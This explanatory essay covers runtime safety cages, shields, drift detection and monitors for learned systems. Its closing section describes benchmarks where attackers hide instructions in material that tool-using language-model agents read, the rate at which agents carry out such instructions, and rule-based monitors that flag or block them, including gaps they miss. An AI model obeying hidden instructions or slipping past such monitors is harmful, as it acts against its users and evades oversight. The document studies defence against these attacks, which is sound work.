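The term "safety cage" entered this field through the car industry. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports that Heckemann and others proposed an independent mechanism that monitors the sensors and divides the car's operation into a valid and an invalid area. If the car is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop or a reduced mode of driving.

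The appeal of Heckemann's proposal was partly regulatory. ISO 26262, the industry's functional-safety standard, assigns safety-critical functions to levels from A to D, with the strictest development rules at D. Under the proposal, the complicated driving function could follow ordinary quality management while the much simpler cage met one of the higher levels.

Borg and colleagues also use the term for a system that checks whether a camera image resembles the training data and, if it doesn't, hands over to conventional software. They discussed this kind of cage in workshops with Swedish car makers. It has to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which is a statistical problem and much less certain than braking calculations.

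A safety cage can help train a controller as well as restrict it. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021) builds on earlier work in which two cages prevented collisions when neural networks made unpredictable decisions on a simulated highway. The newer system uses each intervention as a training signal, so the controller learns to avoid situations that trigger interventions.

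Researchers in reinforcement learning call their version of a safety cage a shield. A system that learns by trial and error needs one because it has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains how a program can compute a shield from a rule in temporal logic and a model of the environment. The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the most harmful move available.

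Suppose a drone must never run out of battery away from its landing pad, and each move of one cell uses one unit of charge. Being one cell away with no charge left is a lost position. Being two cells away with one unit is also lost, because even the best move leads to the first position. The program works backwards like this until it finds no more lost positions, and the shield then forbids every move into one of them. The drone is safe as long as it has at least one unit of charge for each cell between it and the pad. If a gust can double the charge that any move uses, the program solves the game as if one always does, and the drone must keep twice as much charge.

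A post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it, while a pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses. Both kinds can be maximally permissive, meaning they block only actions that could lead to a violation. But the table of positions used to compute a shield grows very quickly with the size of the environment, and in continuous space and time no general algorithm can compute a maximally permissive shield. Engineers then have to use simpler models or accept shields that block some harmless actions.

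The game also needs a model of everything in the environment that affects safety. In a partly unknown environment, nobody can say in advance exactly which actions are unsafe. A probabilistic shield relaxes this requirement by blocking an action only if the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. The estimate still comes from a model, and drift can make that model wrong.

### The aviation standard

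The standards body ASTM International turned the Simplex idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The GlobalSpec catalogue lists editions from September 2017 and July 2021, and no later revision. The first edition was for unmanned aircraft. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops "unmanned" from the title, and its scope allows use on some crewed aircraft.

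The standard calls the part that nobody can certify by traditional methods the "complex function". It might be a learned autopilot, or a bought-in component whose source code is unavailable. Four trusted components surround it:

- An input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the other components use them.
- A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour by the complex function or the whole aircraft.
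- A switch decides whose commands reach the aircraft, on the monitor's instructions.
- One or more recovery functions take over when needed.

The components of a safety cage must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job would normally require. If a fault in the autopilot could destroy the aircraft, the cage has to meet the strictest level, but the autopilot doesn't have to.

The coverage rule is the most useful part for a system that changes. As Nagarajan and colleagues describe it, the applicant lists the conditions in which the complex function is meant to work, such as its range of speeds. Under all of these conditions, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing for some condition, the applicant must add it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a drone whose monitor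 relies on satellite positioning could not fly under bridges that block the signal.

One of the standard's worked examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. The cage overrides unsafe manoeuvres, and the pilot is a second backup who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The example illustrates how the design would work and does not describe an approved product. A stated aim of the 2021 edition is to let makers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable while the new version stays within the covered conditions, because the cage's design did not depend on the old version's behaviour.

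The approach assumes that the monitor and the backup are easier to verify than the part they guard. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, asks whether engineers can achieve this. It seems to have been possible in his demonstration, where a neural network steered an aircraft along a taxiway by using camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance from satellite signals, motion sensors and traditional image processing. The cage relied on the monitor with the highest confidence and could order the aircraft to carry on, slow down or halt.

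To provoke failures, the team used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The cage intervened and kept the aircraft safe. But other instruments can measure an aircraft's position on a runway, whereas a simple, independent check is much harder to find for a network that recognises pedestrians.

### Interventions as a sign of drift

Each intervention records a command that the cage had to change. Hobbs and colleagues propose counting the time steps in which the backup is in control, mainly to compare cages. This count can also help detect drift in the controller.

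Suppose the cage overrode the drone's route planner 20 times per 1,000 minutes of flight before the December update and 45 times after it. If interventions were independent, chance alone would usually keep the count within about 9 of the average, though the real spread is wider because interventions tend to come in bursts. A jump to 45 needs an explanation, which might be the new planner, gustier weather or harder routes. Engineers can isolate the planner's effect by giving both planners the same recorded situations and counting how many of each planner's requests the cage would change.

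A count of the safety cage's interventions is useful only if the records are good. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends logging the requested and executed actions separately, because frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. For example, a drone might fly for a year without an accident because the cage keeps correcting its planner, even as the planner gets steadily worse. The count may fall because the controller has improved or because someone has loosened the threshold to stop the interruptions. According to the paper, loosening the threshold for that reason can hide declining safety.

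Counting interventions also misses a more serious problem, as the car with worn brakes shows. Its cage still intervenes at 125 metres, as often as before, so the count stays flat although the guarantee no longer holds. The intervention rate tracks changes in the controller's commands, but it may not reveal changes in the vehicle itself. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore recommends monitoring the physical assumptions as well. This is easy for the car, because its braking can be measured at every ordinary stop and compared with the 8 metres per second squared in the model.

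A cage can even cause drift. When it pushes a robot off its intended path, the robot ends up in states that its training examples may not have covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) analyses this problem for robot policies that learn from human demonstrations. If the policy performs poorly in those states, one intervention may lead to another, and the rising number of interventions will partly reflect the cage's own effect. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations, so that they cover more of the states the robot may end up in.

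### Does a tight cage defeat the purpose?

Developers use learning because it finds better ways to act than engineers can write down. If a cage blocks most of those ways, developers might as well install a simple controller. Hobbs and colleagues partly agree. They advise against a cage where a simple controller meets the requirements, because a cage adds cost, testing and components that can fail.

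Even a good cage can measurably reduce performance. *SAFTER* (2026) filters a robot's actions according to whether it could still recover afterwards. On obstacle courses not seen in training, it improved the success rate, but successful runs generally took longer than with filters that use only the current state. However, a robot that never crashes during training can spend more of its time on the task. Könighofer and colleagues report several studies in which a shield improved the learner's performance, where following the safety rule also helped with the task.

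The usual reply is that the envelope can start small and widen as evidence accumulates, as when the drone moved from light wind to stronger wind. How well this answers the objection depends on what the evidence is about. Suppose the car's sensors can detect a wall 125 metres away. If engineers can vouch only for braking of 6 metres per second squared, the cage has to cap the speed at 38.7 metres per second. Tests that establish braking of 8 metres per second squared would raise the cap to 44.7 metres per second. Because this evidence is about the brakes, it remains valid whatever the controller learns next.

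Widening the envelope on the basis of the controller's good record is riskier. That record comes from operation inside the old envelope, with the cage correcting mistakes, and an update to the controller can make it out of date. The log of requested actions is better evidence than the log of executed ones, but neither covers conditions that the cage never let the system enter. Evidence about those conditions has to come from simulation or supervised trials. The licensing authority then decides whether to permit the wider envelope.

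### When there is no safe place to stop

The backup can usually bring a car or a hovering drone to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft would fall if it stopped in flight. For vehicles that cannot stop safely, Hobbs and colleagues replace the resting point with a motion the vehicle can repeat safely. An aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can orbit another craft at a safe distance. The cage then lets a command through only if the vehicle can still reach that circle or orbit afterwards.

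A spacecraft can coast in a parking orbit without using fuel. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, so its guarantee has a time limit unless the cage also reserves enough fuel to land. Dunlap and colleagues arrange the fallbacks in order of severity, starting from the normal controller, which is Plan A. Plan B is a filter that corrects the controller. Plan C moves the spacecraft to a parking orbit and keeps it there until a set condition is met, such as an operator finishing an investigation. Plan D does whatever prevents the loss of the spacecraft.

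Stopping can itself be dangerous. A halted aircraft blocks the runway, so Cofer's cage slows the aircraft first if it can, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which monitors safety functions that are themselves learned, notes that stopping a robot at the alarm means abandoning its task, so stopping has a drawback even where it is safe.

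Two hazards may also require opposite responses. For example, a drone might have to leave its permitted area, crossing the geofence, to avoid hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that handles the most critical hazard first, as a human pilot would, even if the drone may then cross the geofence. A single cage that handles both hazards together can sometimes find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to build and takes longer.

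Sometimes a safety cage's least bad option is to sacrifice the vehicle. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo drones in which the cage ends the flight if the drone breaches its geofence, so that it cannot fly on over a populated area. This protects people on the ground only because the planned routes cross empty land.

If no acceptable fallback exists, the only option under the coverage rule in F3269 is to forbid operation in those conditions. The cage has to enforce that ban while the vehicle can still turn back, because once a crash is inevitable, a controller can only reduce the damage. *Who Improves the Robot?* points out that restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't help when the cause is a mechanical fault or a slippery surface.

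## Detecting drift when the right answers are unknown

The safety cage of the car with worn brakes failed because nobody had noticed that the braking had changed. Detecting such a change from a stream of ordinary cases is a statistical problem. A drift detector pools evidence from many cases and, after each case or batch, either raises an alarm or continues monitoring, whereas an out-of-distribution detector assesses one input at a time. A single wrong answer is poor evidence of drift, since a system with a 2% error rate makes on average one mistake in every 50 cases even when nothing has changed.

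A detector that repeatedly checks for drift can err by raising a false alarm or by raising a true alarm late. Suppose a drone's speed estimate counts as an error if it is off by more than 2 metres per second, and the error rate has doubled from 2% at release to 4%. Engineers later work out the true speed for a sample of cases, called the labelled cases.

### Weighing the evidence case by case

The likelihood-ratio test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each labelled case, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result if the error rate is 4%, divided by the probability if the rate is 2%. An error multiplies the score by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and a correct estimate by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 1,000.

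If the error rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1,

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 coins, however long the game lasts. This result is known as Ville's inequality. It caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 0.1%, even if the engineers look at the score after every case. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

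The delay is easier to calculate with logarithms. An error adds 0.693 to the logarithm of the score and a correct estimate subtracts 0.0206. At an error rate of 4%, the average gain per case is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.0079. The test therefore needs about ln(1000)/0.0079, or some 870 labelled cases, in which the drone makes about 35 errors instead of 17. (The true average is about 30 cases higher, because the last error usually carries the score past the line.)

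If engineers label one case in a hundred, the drone makes about 87,000 estimates before they have 870 labelled cases. At 1,000 estimates a day, that takes nearly three months, during which the drone makes about 1,740 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

Larger changes can be detected much sooner. A test designed to detect a jump from 2% to 8% needs about 130 labelled cases, while one designed for a rise to 2.5% needs nearly 12,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a similar relationship for a more general method, whose expected delay is shorter when the model's average loss rises more.

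### Cumulative sums

The calculation assumed that the test and the drift began at the same time. If the drone first completes 10,000 labelled cases at the old error rate, the logarithm of the score falls by about 63. Once the error rate doubles, the score takes about 8,000 more cases to return to its starting value.

A cumulative-sum test avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h.

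Here ℓₜ is +0.693 after an error and −0.0206 after a correct estimate. With h set to 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, the average delay is about 780 labelled cases, however long the drone worked well beforehand.

In return, the test loses its lifetime guarantee. It will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so the relevant measure is the average time until that happens. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) cites a 1971 result by Lorden that gives a minimum for this average. If a new test starts at every case, each with a chance δ of ever raising a false alarm, and the first to reach its limit triggers the alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. For the drone, this guarantees an average of at least 1,000 cases, but the actual average in this simple example is about 200,000. Raising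 h to 9.2 makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds about 290 cases to the delay.

### Comparing recent cases with a reference

A simpler method, which many engineers would use, is to count the errors in the latest block of 200 labelled cases and compare the count with the four expected at the reference rate of 2%. The table compares two such rules with the cumulative sum, assuming that cases are independent and that drift begins at the start of a block, when the cumulative sum is zero.

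| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors in a block of 200 | 4,000 cases | 360 cases |
| 12 or more errors in a block of 200 | 250,000 cases | 1,900 cases |
| Cumulative sum reaches 6.9 | 200,000 cases | 780 cases |

The low limit detects drift quickly but gives a false alarm in about one block in 20. With the high limit, false alarms are about as rare as with the cumulative sum, but the delay is more than twice as long because the test starts again with each block, ignoring earlier evidence.

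Checking more often raises the false-alarm rate if the test was designed to be run only once. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard statistical bound with a 10% false-alarm rate. The rate stayed within 10% when they checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but quickly rose above 10% when they checked continuously. Dividing the 10% among the planned checks restores the guarantee but makes the test less sensitive.

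The likelihood-ratio test allows any number of looks, but it requires the old and new error rates, and nobody knows the new one in advance. The method that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose needs neither. It calculates an upper bound U₀ on the error rate in the reference data and, after each new case, a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm rule is

Lₜ > U₀ + ε,

where ε is the rise that the engineers are prepared to tolerate. The lower bounds are anytime-valid, and the drift can take any form as long as the cases are independent.

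This generality makes drift harder to detect. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 reference cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the reference rate, which is more than the rise from 2% to 4%, though the uncertainty is smaller when errors are rare. The average since monitoring began also changes slowly. After 10,000 cases at 2%, the drone must complete another 10,000 at 4% before its average reaches 3%.

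### A few labels and many predictions

Labels cost money, but unlabelled cases arrive all the time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the missing labels and then corrects for that model's mistakes. Suppose the guessed labels give an error rate of 3% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases they give 2.5%, while the true labels give 4%. The guessed rate is therefore 1.5 points too low, and the corrected estimate for the unlabelled cases is 4.5%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though a poor model does less to reduce the number of true labels needed.

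In the main test, an image classifier received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step while the images grew noisier. Its average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. The unlabelled images therefore cut the delay by about a fifth, from about 200 steps to 160. These delays also depend on the permitted chance of a false alarm, which was 25%, much higher than the drone's 0.1%.

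### Proxies for the missing answers

Without labels, a monitor has to track something that tends to change when errors become more common. The three main proxies are statistics of the inputs, the model's confidence, and disagreement between models.

Input statistics detect change, but many changes do no harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. When they applied it to records from later half-years, the data had shifted, but the model performed about as well as before. People are also poor judges of which changes matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, and the most harmful distortion was moving the digit, arguably the mildest to a human eye.

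Performance can also fall when the inputs look much the same. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs collected to resemble an older test set, CIFAR-10, yet image classifiers do worse on it. Nguyen and colleagues gave several detectors samples of 50 of the new photographs, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Five tests for a shift in the data raised alarms on only 4–12% of the samples, about as often as expected by chance. The two best methods based on disagreement raised alarms on 74% and 83%. The gap between the two kinds of detector was much smaller for tissue slides from different hospitals, where staining and imaging vary visibly. Two of the five shift tests raised alarms on 87% and 89% of the 50-image samples of slides.

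Nguyen and colleagues' disagreement method creates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all consistent with the training data. On familiar inputs, the versions mostly give the same answers. The monitor records the highest disagreement rate between any version and the main model, and raises an alarm if that rate is above nearly all the values from the reference data. The method needs no training data after release, but its results were erratic on small samples. On a heart-disease dataset, it detected 69% of the harmful shifts on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points between repetitions.

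Confidence is easier to monitor because most classifiers already output it. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses it for models that keep adjusting their parameters to unlabelled inputs. The monitor takes the share of recent cases in which the model was unsure and subtracts the share of reference cases in which it was unsure but right. If the model was unsure in 9% of recent cases, and unsure but right in 5% of reference cases, the difference, 4%, is roughly a lower bound on the error rate.

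On images with heavy noise, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It also detected a model that had collapsed during adaptation and was giving every image the same label. But the bound assumes that unnecessary doubts have not become more common, or that confident errors have increased enough to make up the difference. Checking this requires labels. This monitor is the one that stayed silent in the test by Zhang and colleagues, although they applied it to a model that did not adapt. Schirmer and colleagues had reported that the assumption was harder to meet in that case.

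No proxy can detect a change like November's camera pod if the mix of inputs stays exactly the same. Even a disagreement test would miss it, because every version of the model was trained on flights without the pod and would predict the same wrong speed.

### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

A monitor can check claims about what will happen next without anyone supplying labels. A barrier certificate involves such a claim. It is a function B, related to the barrier functions in safety filters, but its value rises towards danger. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. If all this holds, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the value of B at the start. When B is a neural network trained on data, the requirement that it not increase on average may not hold, or may stop holding as conditions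 change.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* tests this condition by betting against it. The evidence M starts at 1 and changes at each step:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (1 + λₜ(Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ)).

The stake λₜ depends only on earlier steps and is capped so that M cannot go below zero. With a stake of 10, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the evidence by 1.2. The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α. If the certificate is valid, the bets are fair or losing, so the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

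The experiments used 1,000 starting states with 1,000 simulated runs from each, and α was 5%. With valid certificates, even the worst starting state produced alarms in only 0.9% of runs. In another experiment, a disturbance from step 100 onwards made a valid certificate false, and the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of the starting states. With a simpler rule, which compares B with its initial value, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for only 18% of them. The better rule stops betting while B is falling, so it doesn't lose the evidence already gathered.

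A harder test used a simulated robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm stopped when an alarm went off. It left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 19 with it. In some of those 19, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise the alarm. The alarm never went off in the 30 runs without a fault.

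These results depended on an "impatient" setting, which lowers the alarm threshold early in a run and raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With the ordinary constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19. The certificate also received 134 exact measurements from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

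The guarantee applies to each run separately. With α at 5%, 1,000 runs under a valid certificate could produce 50 false alarms on average. The evidence also resets to 1 at the start of each run, so evidence of a drift too weak to trigger an alarm within one run never accumulates across several.

### Failure rates by situation

An overall error rate can hide a change even when every case has a label. Suppose the drone flies half the time in gusts and half in calm air. December's update cuts its error rate in gusts from 6% to 3% but raises it in calm air from 1% to 4%. The overall rate stays at 3.5%.

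*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as combinations of weather and light, and estimates the failure probability in each. It tests the method on a camera model that detects people in driving images. The estimate for each situation is (r + 1)/(n + 2), where the model found r of n people, which pulls estimates from very few cases towards one half.

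| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

The overall figure describes clear days well but gives almost no information about fog at dawn. The 25% is based on only 22 people, so it is very uncertain, and the method reports that uncertainty alongside the estimate. Engineers can then collect more foggy images or keep the car out of fog until they have them. If the system cannot identify the situation with certainty, it divides the evidence among the possible situations. For example, a failure that has an 80% probability of having occurred in rain counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain.

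This method estimates failure rates but does not detect drift. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a fixed failure rate in each situation and gives old evidence the same weight as new, so its estimates can become overconfident after a change. If an update reduced the share of people detected on clear days from 65% to 50%, the estimate would still be 62% after 1,000 more people. Running a separate drift test in each situation would solve this, but detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4% would again take about 870 labels per situation, and rare situations may never produce that many.

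### Slow drift and moving references

Slow drift can stay below any threshold applied only to recent changes. Suppose the drone's error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, doubling from 2% to 4% in 20 months. Each month differs from the one before by only a tenth of a point, and detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% with the likelihood-ratio test would take about 275,000 labelled cases. By the twentieth month, the difference from the original reference is two points, which is easier to detect.

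Even with a fixed reference, a tolerance can hide a trend. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored models on satellite images from successive years, the error rate rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance of 5 percentage points, so the monitor correctly raised no alarm. An operator who sees only the alarm would not know about the rise, so the estimated error rate is worth displaying too.

In a learning system, developers may also replace the reference data after an update, because the old model's outputs no longer describe the new model. Suppose the monitor tolerates a rise of one percentage point in the error rate over the latest reference, and each of five updates raises the drone's error rate by almost that much. Every update passes, but the error rate climbs from 2% to nearly 7%.

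Some parts of the monitor have to change with the model. One adaptation method that Schirmer and colleagues studied trains the model to be less uncertain, so its uncertainty falls even if its error rate doesn't. They therefore reset the threshold for "unsure" after each adaptation, using the same 1,000 labelled reference cases. They still compare against the original model's error rate, so small losses in accuracy add up in the comparison.

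The barrier-certificate experiments show that a new reference can stop alarms entirely. In the experiment with the disturbance, 47% of all runs raised an alarm, and retraining the certificate on the new data reduced this to zero. The system itself had not changed, since it had no controller to retrain, so the drop is not evidence that it became safer. Retraining did no harm here, because the system had never left its safe region and the old certificate had become false.

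For the robot arm, they kept the certificate fixed and corrected the controller's commands instead. Alarms fell from 76% to 18% of the faulty runs, and the share in which the arm left its workspace fell from 46% to under 1%. In a third experiment, they retrained the controller and the certificate together, and the alarms again fell to zero. The improvement was real, because the share of runs that left the safe region also fell, from 43% to 0.04%, and that measure does not depend on the certificate.

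## Laboratory tests of monitors on fixed and learning models

In the drone example, the cumulative-sum test needed about 780 labelled cases to detect a doubled error rate. But a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway has to use or reject each image as it arrives, so it needs a monitor that judges one input at a time. In the laboratory, researchers know the right answer for every image, so they can count the errors such a monitor catches, the errors it misses and the good outputs it rejects.

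### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors for learned models by what they check. An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain. It usually applies fixed rules to instrument readings, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software. An unusual-input monitor rejects inputs that differ too much from the training data. A model-error monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs of a mistake after the model has processed the input.

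Suppose an aircraft approaches a runway from 5 degrees to one side when the permitted limit is 4 degrees. The operating-conditions monitor should reject the image, however clear it is. If the aircraft is in the right place but low sun has washed out the image, the unusual-input monitor should flag it. If the image is clear and ordinary but the model marks a taxiway as the runway, only the model-error monitor could detect the mistake.

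The first two kinds don't check for errors directly, and the drift experiments showed that unfamiliar inputs are only a rough guide to error.

A model-error monitor can check a single output for low confidence and for disagreement between models, two proxies also used in drift detection. Other designs check whether successive outputs are consistent, or compare the model's internal values with those recorded when it answered correctly. Researchers often call such methods out-of-distribution detectors. Dario and colleagues avoid that name for any method that uses the model's internal values, because a strange value may come from an unusual image or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

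### Building the monitors for a runway detector

They used YOLOv5-n, a small, fast network that draws a box around each runway it finds in an image, and trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. Although the dataset was made for this task, about 36% of its original training images showed the runway from outside the approach path the researchers had specified, so they removed those images before training.

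The operating-conditions monitor checked six numbers: the distance to the runway, the vertical and sideways angles of the approach, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. The vertical angle, for instance, had to be between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. The experiment took these numbers from the dataset's records, whereas in flight they would come from satellite positioning and motion sensors.

To build the unusual-input monitor, the researchers measured four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges. They fitted a curve to each property and cut off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejected a new image if any of the four properties fell outside its usual range.

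The model-error monitor used numbers from the layer just before the detector's output. The researchers collected these numbers for correct detections in the training images, sorted them into groups and drew a "box" around each group, defined by the lowest and highest value of each number. If a group's first number ranged from 2 to 5 and its second from 1 to 3, a detection with the values 4 and 2 would pass, but one with the values 4 and 6 would fail unless it fell inside another group's box.

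### Results on 2,212 images

The test images showed 79 runways that the detector had never seen. The detector erred on 20.2% of the images. A predicted box counted as an error if the area it shared with the true box was less than 70% of the area the two covered together. Under this strict standard, a box of the right size fails if it sits 18% of its width too far to one side, so some of the errors were imprecise boxes rather than missed runways.

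The experiment used three measures, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share on which the monitor rejects a wrong output, residual hazard is the share on which it accepts a wrong output, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
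| Unusual inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together caught more errors than any pair, so they detect partly different problems. But for each error they caught, they rejected about three correct outputs.

Out of 1,000 images, the three monitors together would accept 592 for the aircraft to use. The model would still be wrong on 105 of these, an error rate of 17.7%, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. The monitors caught 97 errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 82. Individually, the operating-conditions and unusual-input monitors barely beat random rejection, while the model-error monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

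This comparison is a little unfair to the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to enforce the approach path. An authority that forbids approaches from 5 degrees off centre wants those images rejected even when the model finds the runway. But the result is similar without the images this monitor rejected. Of every 1,000 images, 795 passed it. Among these, the other two monitors caught 51 errors, missed 105 and rejected 152 correct outputs, which is again about three correct outputs rejected for each error caught.

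Dario and colleagues judge that availability with such monitors is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, and more elaborate ones may do better. They also treated every image separately, while a real camera delivers many images during one approach, so the 31.1% is not the share of landings that a pilot would have to abandon. A single rejected image may hardly matter if the next one passes, but a long run of rejections would leave the aircraft without guidance.

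### Corrupted images

In a second test, the researchers damaged the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths. The damage did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the operating-conditions monitor could not detect it. The table gives four of the fifteen results, again as shares of all images.

| Damage | Detector erred | Unusual-input monitor: errors caught | Unusual-input monitor: correct outputs rejected | Model-error monitor: errors caught | Model-error monitor: correct outputs rejected |
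|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The unusual-input monitor caught every error under heavy noise because it rejected every image, which is sensible when the detector is wrong four times out of five. It also rejected nearly every image under light noise, although the detector was still right on about two thirds of them. It accepted most images with frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, presumably because the four properties often stayed within their usual ranges.

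The model-error monitor, the best of the three on clean images, caught only about 6% of the errors under heavy noise. It depends on the detector's internal values, and the same noise that causes the detector's errors also disturbs those values. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out unusual images first and using the model-error monitor on the rest.

The researchers accept the high rejection rates on damaged images because such damage is rare in practice. That seems right for camera failures, but some airports have fog for weeks of the year. The stated operating conditions exclude fog, and a visibility sensor could enforce this directly. The dataset contained no weather readings, so the monitor in the experiment had to rely on the image alone.

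### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send an email, pay a bill or delete a file. Every tool call leaves an entry in a log. A monitor can apply temporal-logic rules directly to these entries, so it might be expected to perform much better than a monitor that must first interpret pixels.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. One rule allows an agent to delete something only after an approval:

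G (delete → O approved),

where O means "at some earlier moment". The others cover payments, sending data outside, switching off protections and changing the settings of devices. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs, a small sample that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22% to 38%. For comparison, the three runway monitors together caught 48% of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct outputs.

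The logic worked, in that three monitoring programs flagged the same 347 of 483 cases in a second collection of attacks. The problem was that AgentDojo's logs do not record approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" could never hold and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Harmless banking tasks also move money, so in that part of the benchmark the rules flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs as well as 97.4% of the attacks.

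A false-alarm rate matters more when attacks are rare. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, 10,000 runs would produce about 70 true alarms and 2,900 false ones. Kekatos and colleagues consider their five rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but too imprecise for blocking actions automatically.

Rules written for a narrower task can do far better. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a small language for rules that stop an agent before it acts. On a benchmark of household tasks, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in some hazard categories without the rules, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the benchmark. One rule forbids pouring water on anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet. This protects the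 laptop in the test, but it would also stop the agent from watering a plant that is not on the list.

A language model also wrote rules for *AgentSpec* from a few examples, and the researchers tested them on new scenarios from the same benchmarks. The rules stopped 95.6% of the risky household scenarios and 87.3% of the risky programs that a coding agent was about to run. In driving, they stopped five out of eight scenarios (62.5%).

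In *ActPlane* (2026), the operating system enforced rules that a program had generated from each user's request before the agent started, without access to the benchmark's scoring. The rules stopped the unsafe action in 78 of the 106 tasks in which the unprotected agent did something unsafe. In the other 28, the agent completed the unsafe action without triggering any rule. Some of that harm consisted of a chat message, which operating-system rules cannot detect.

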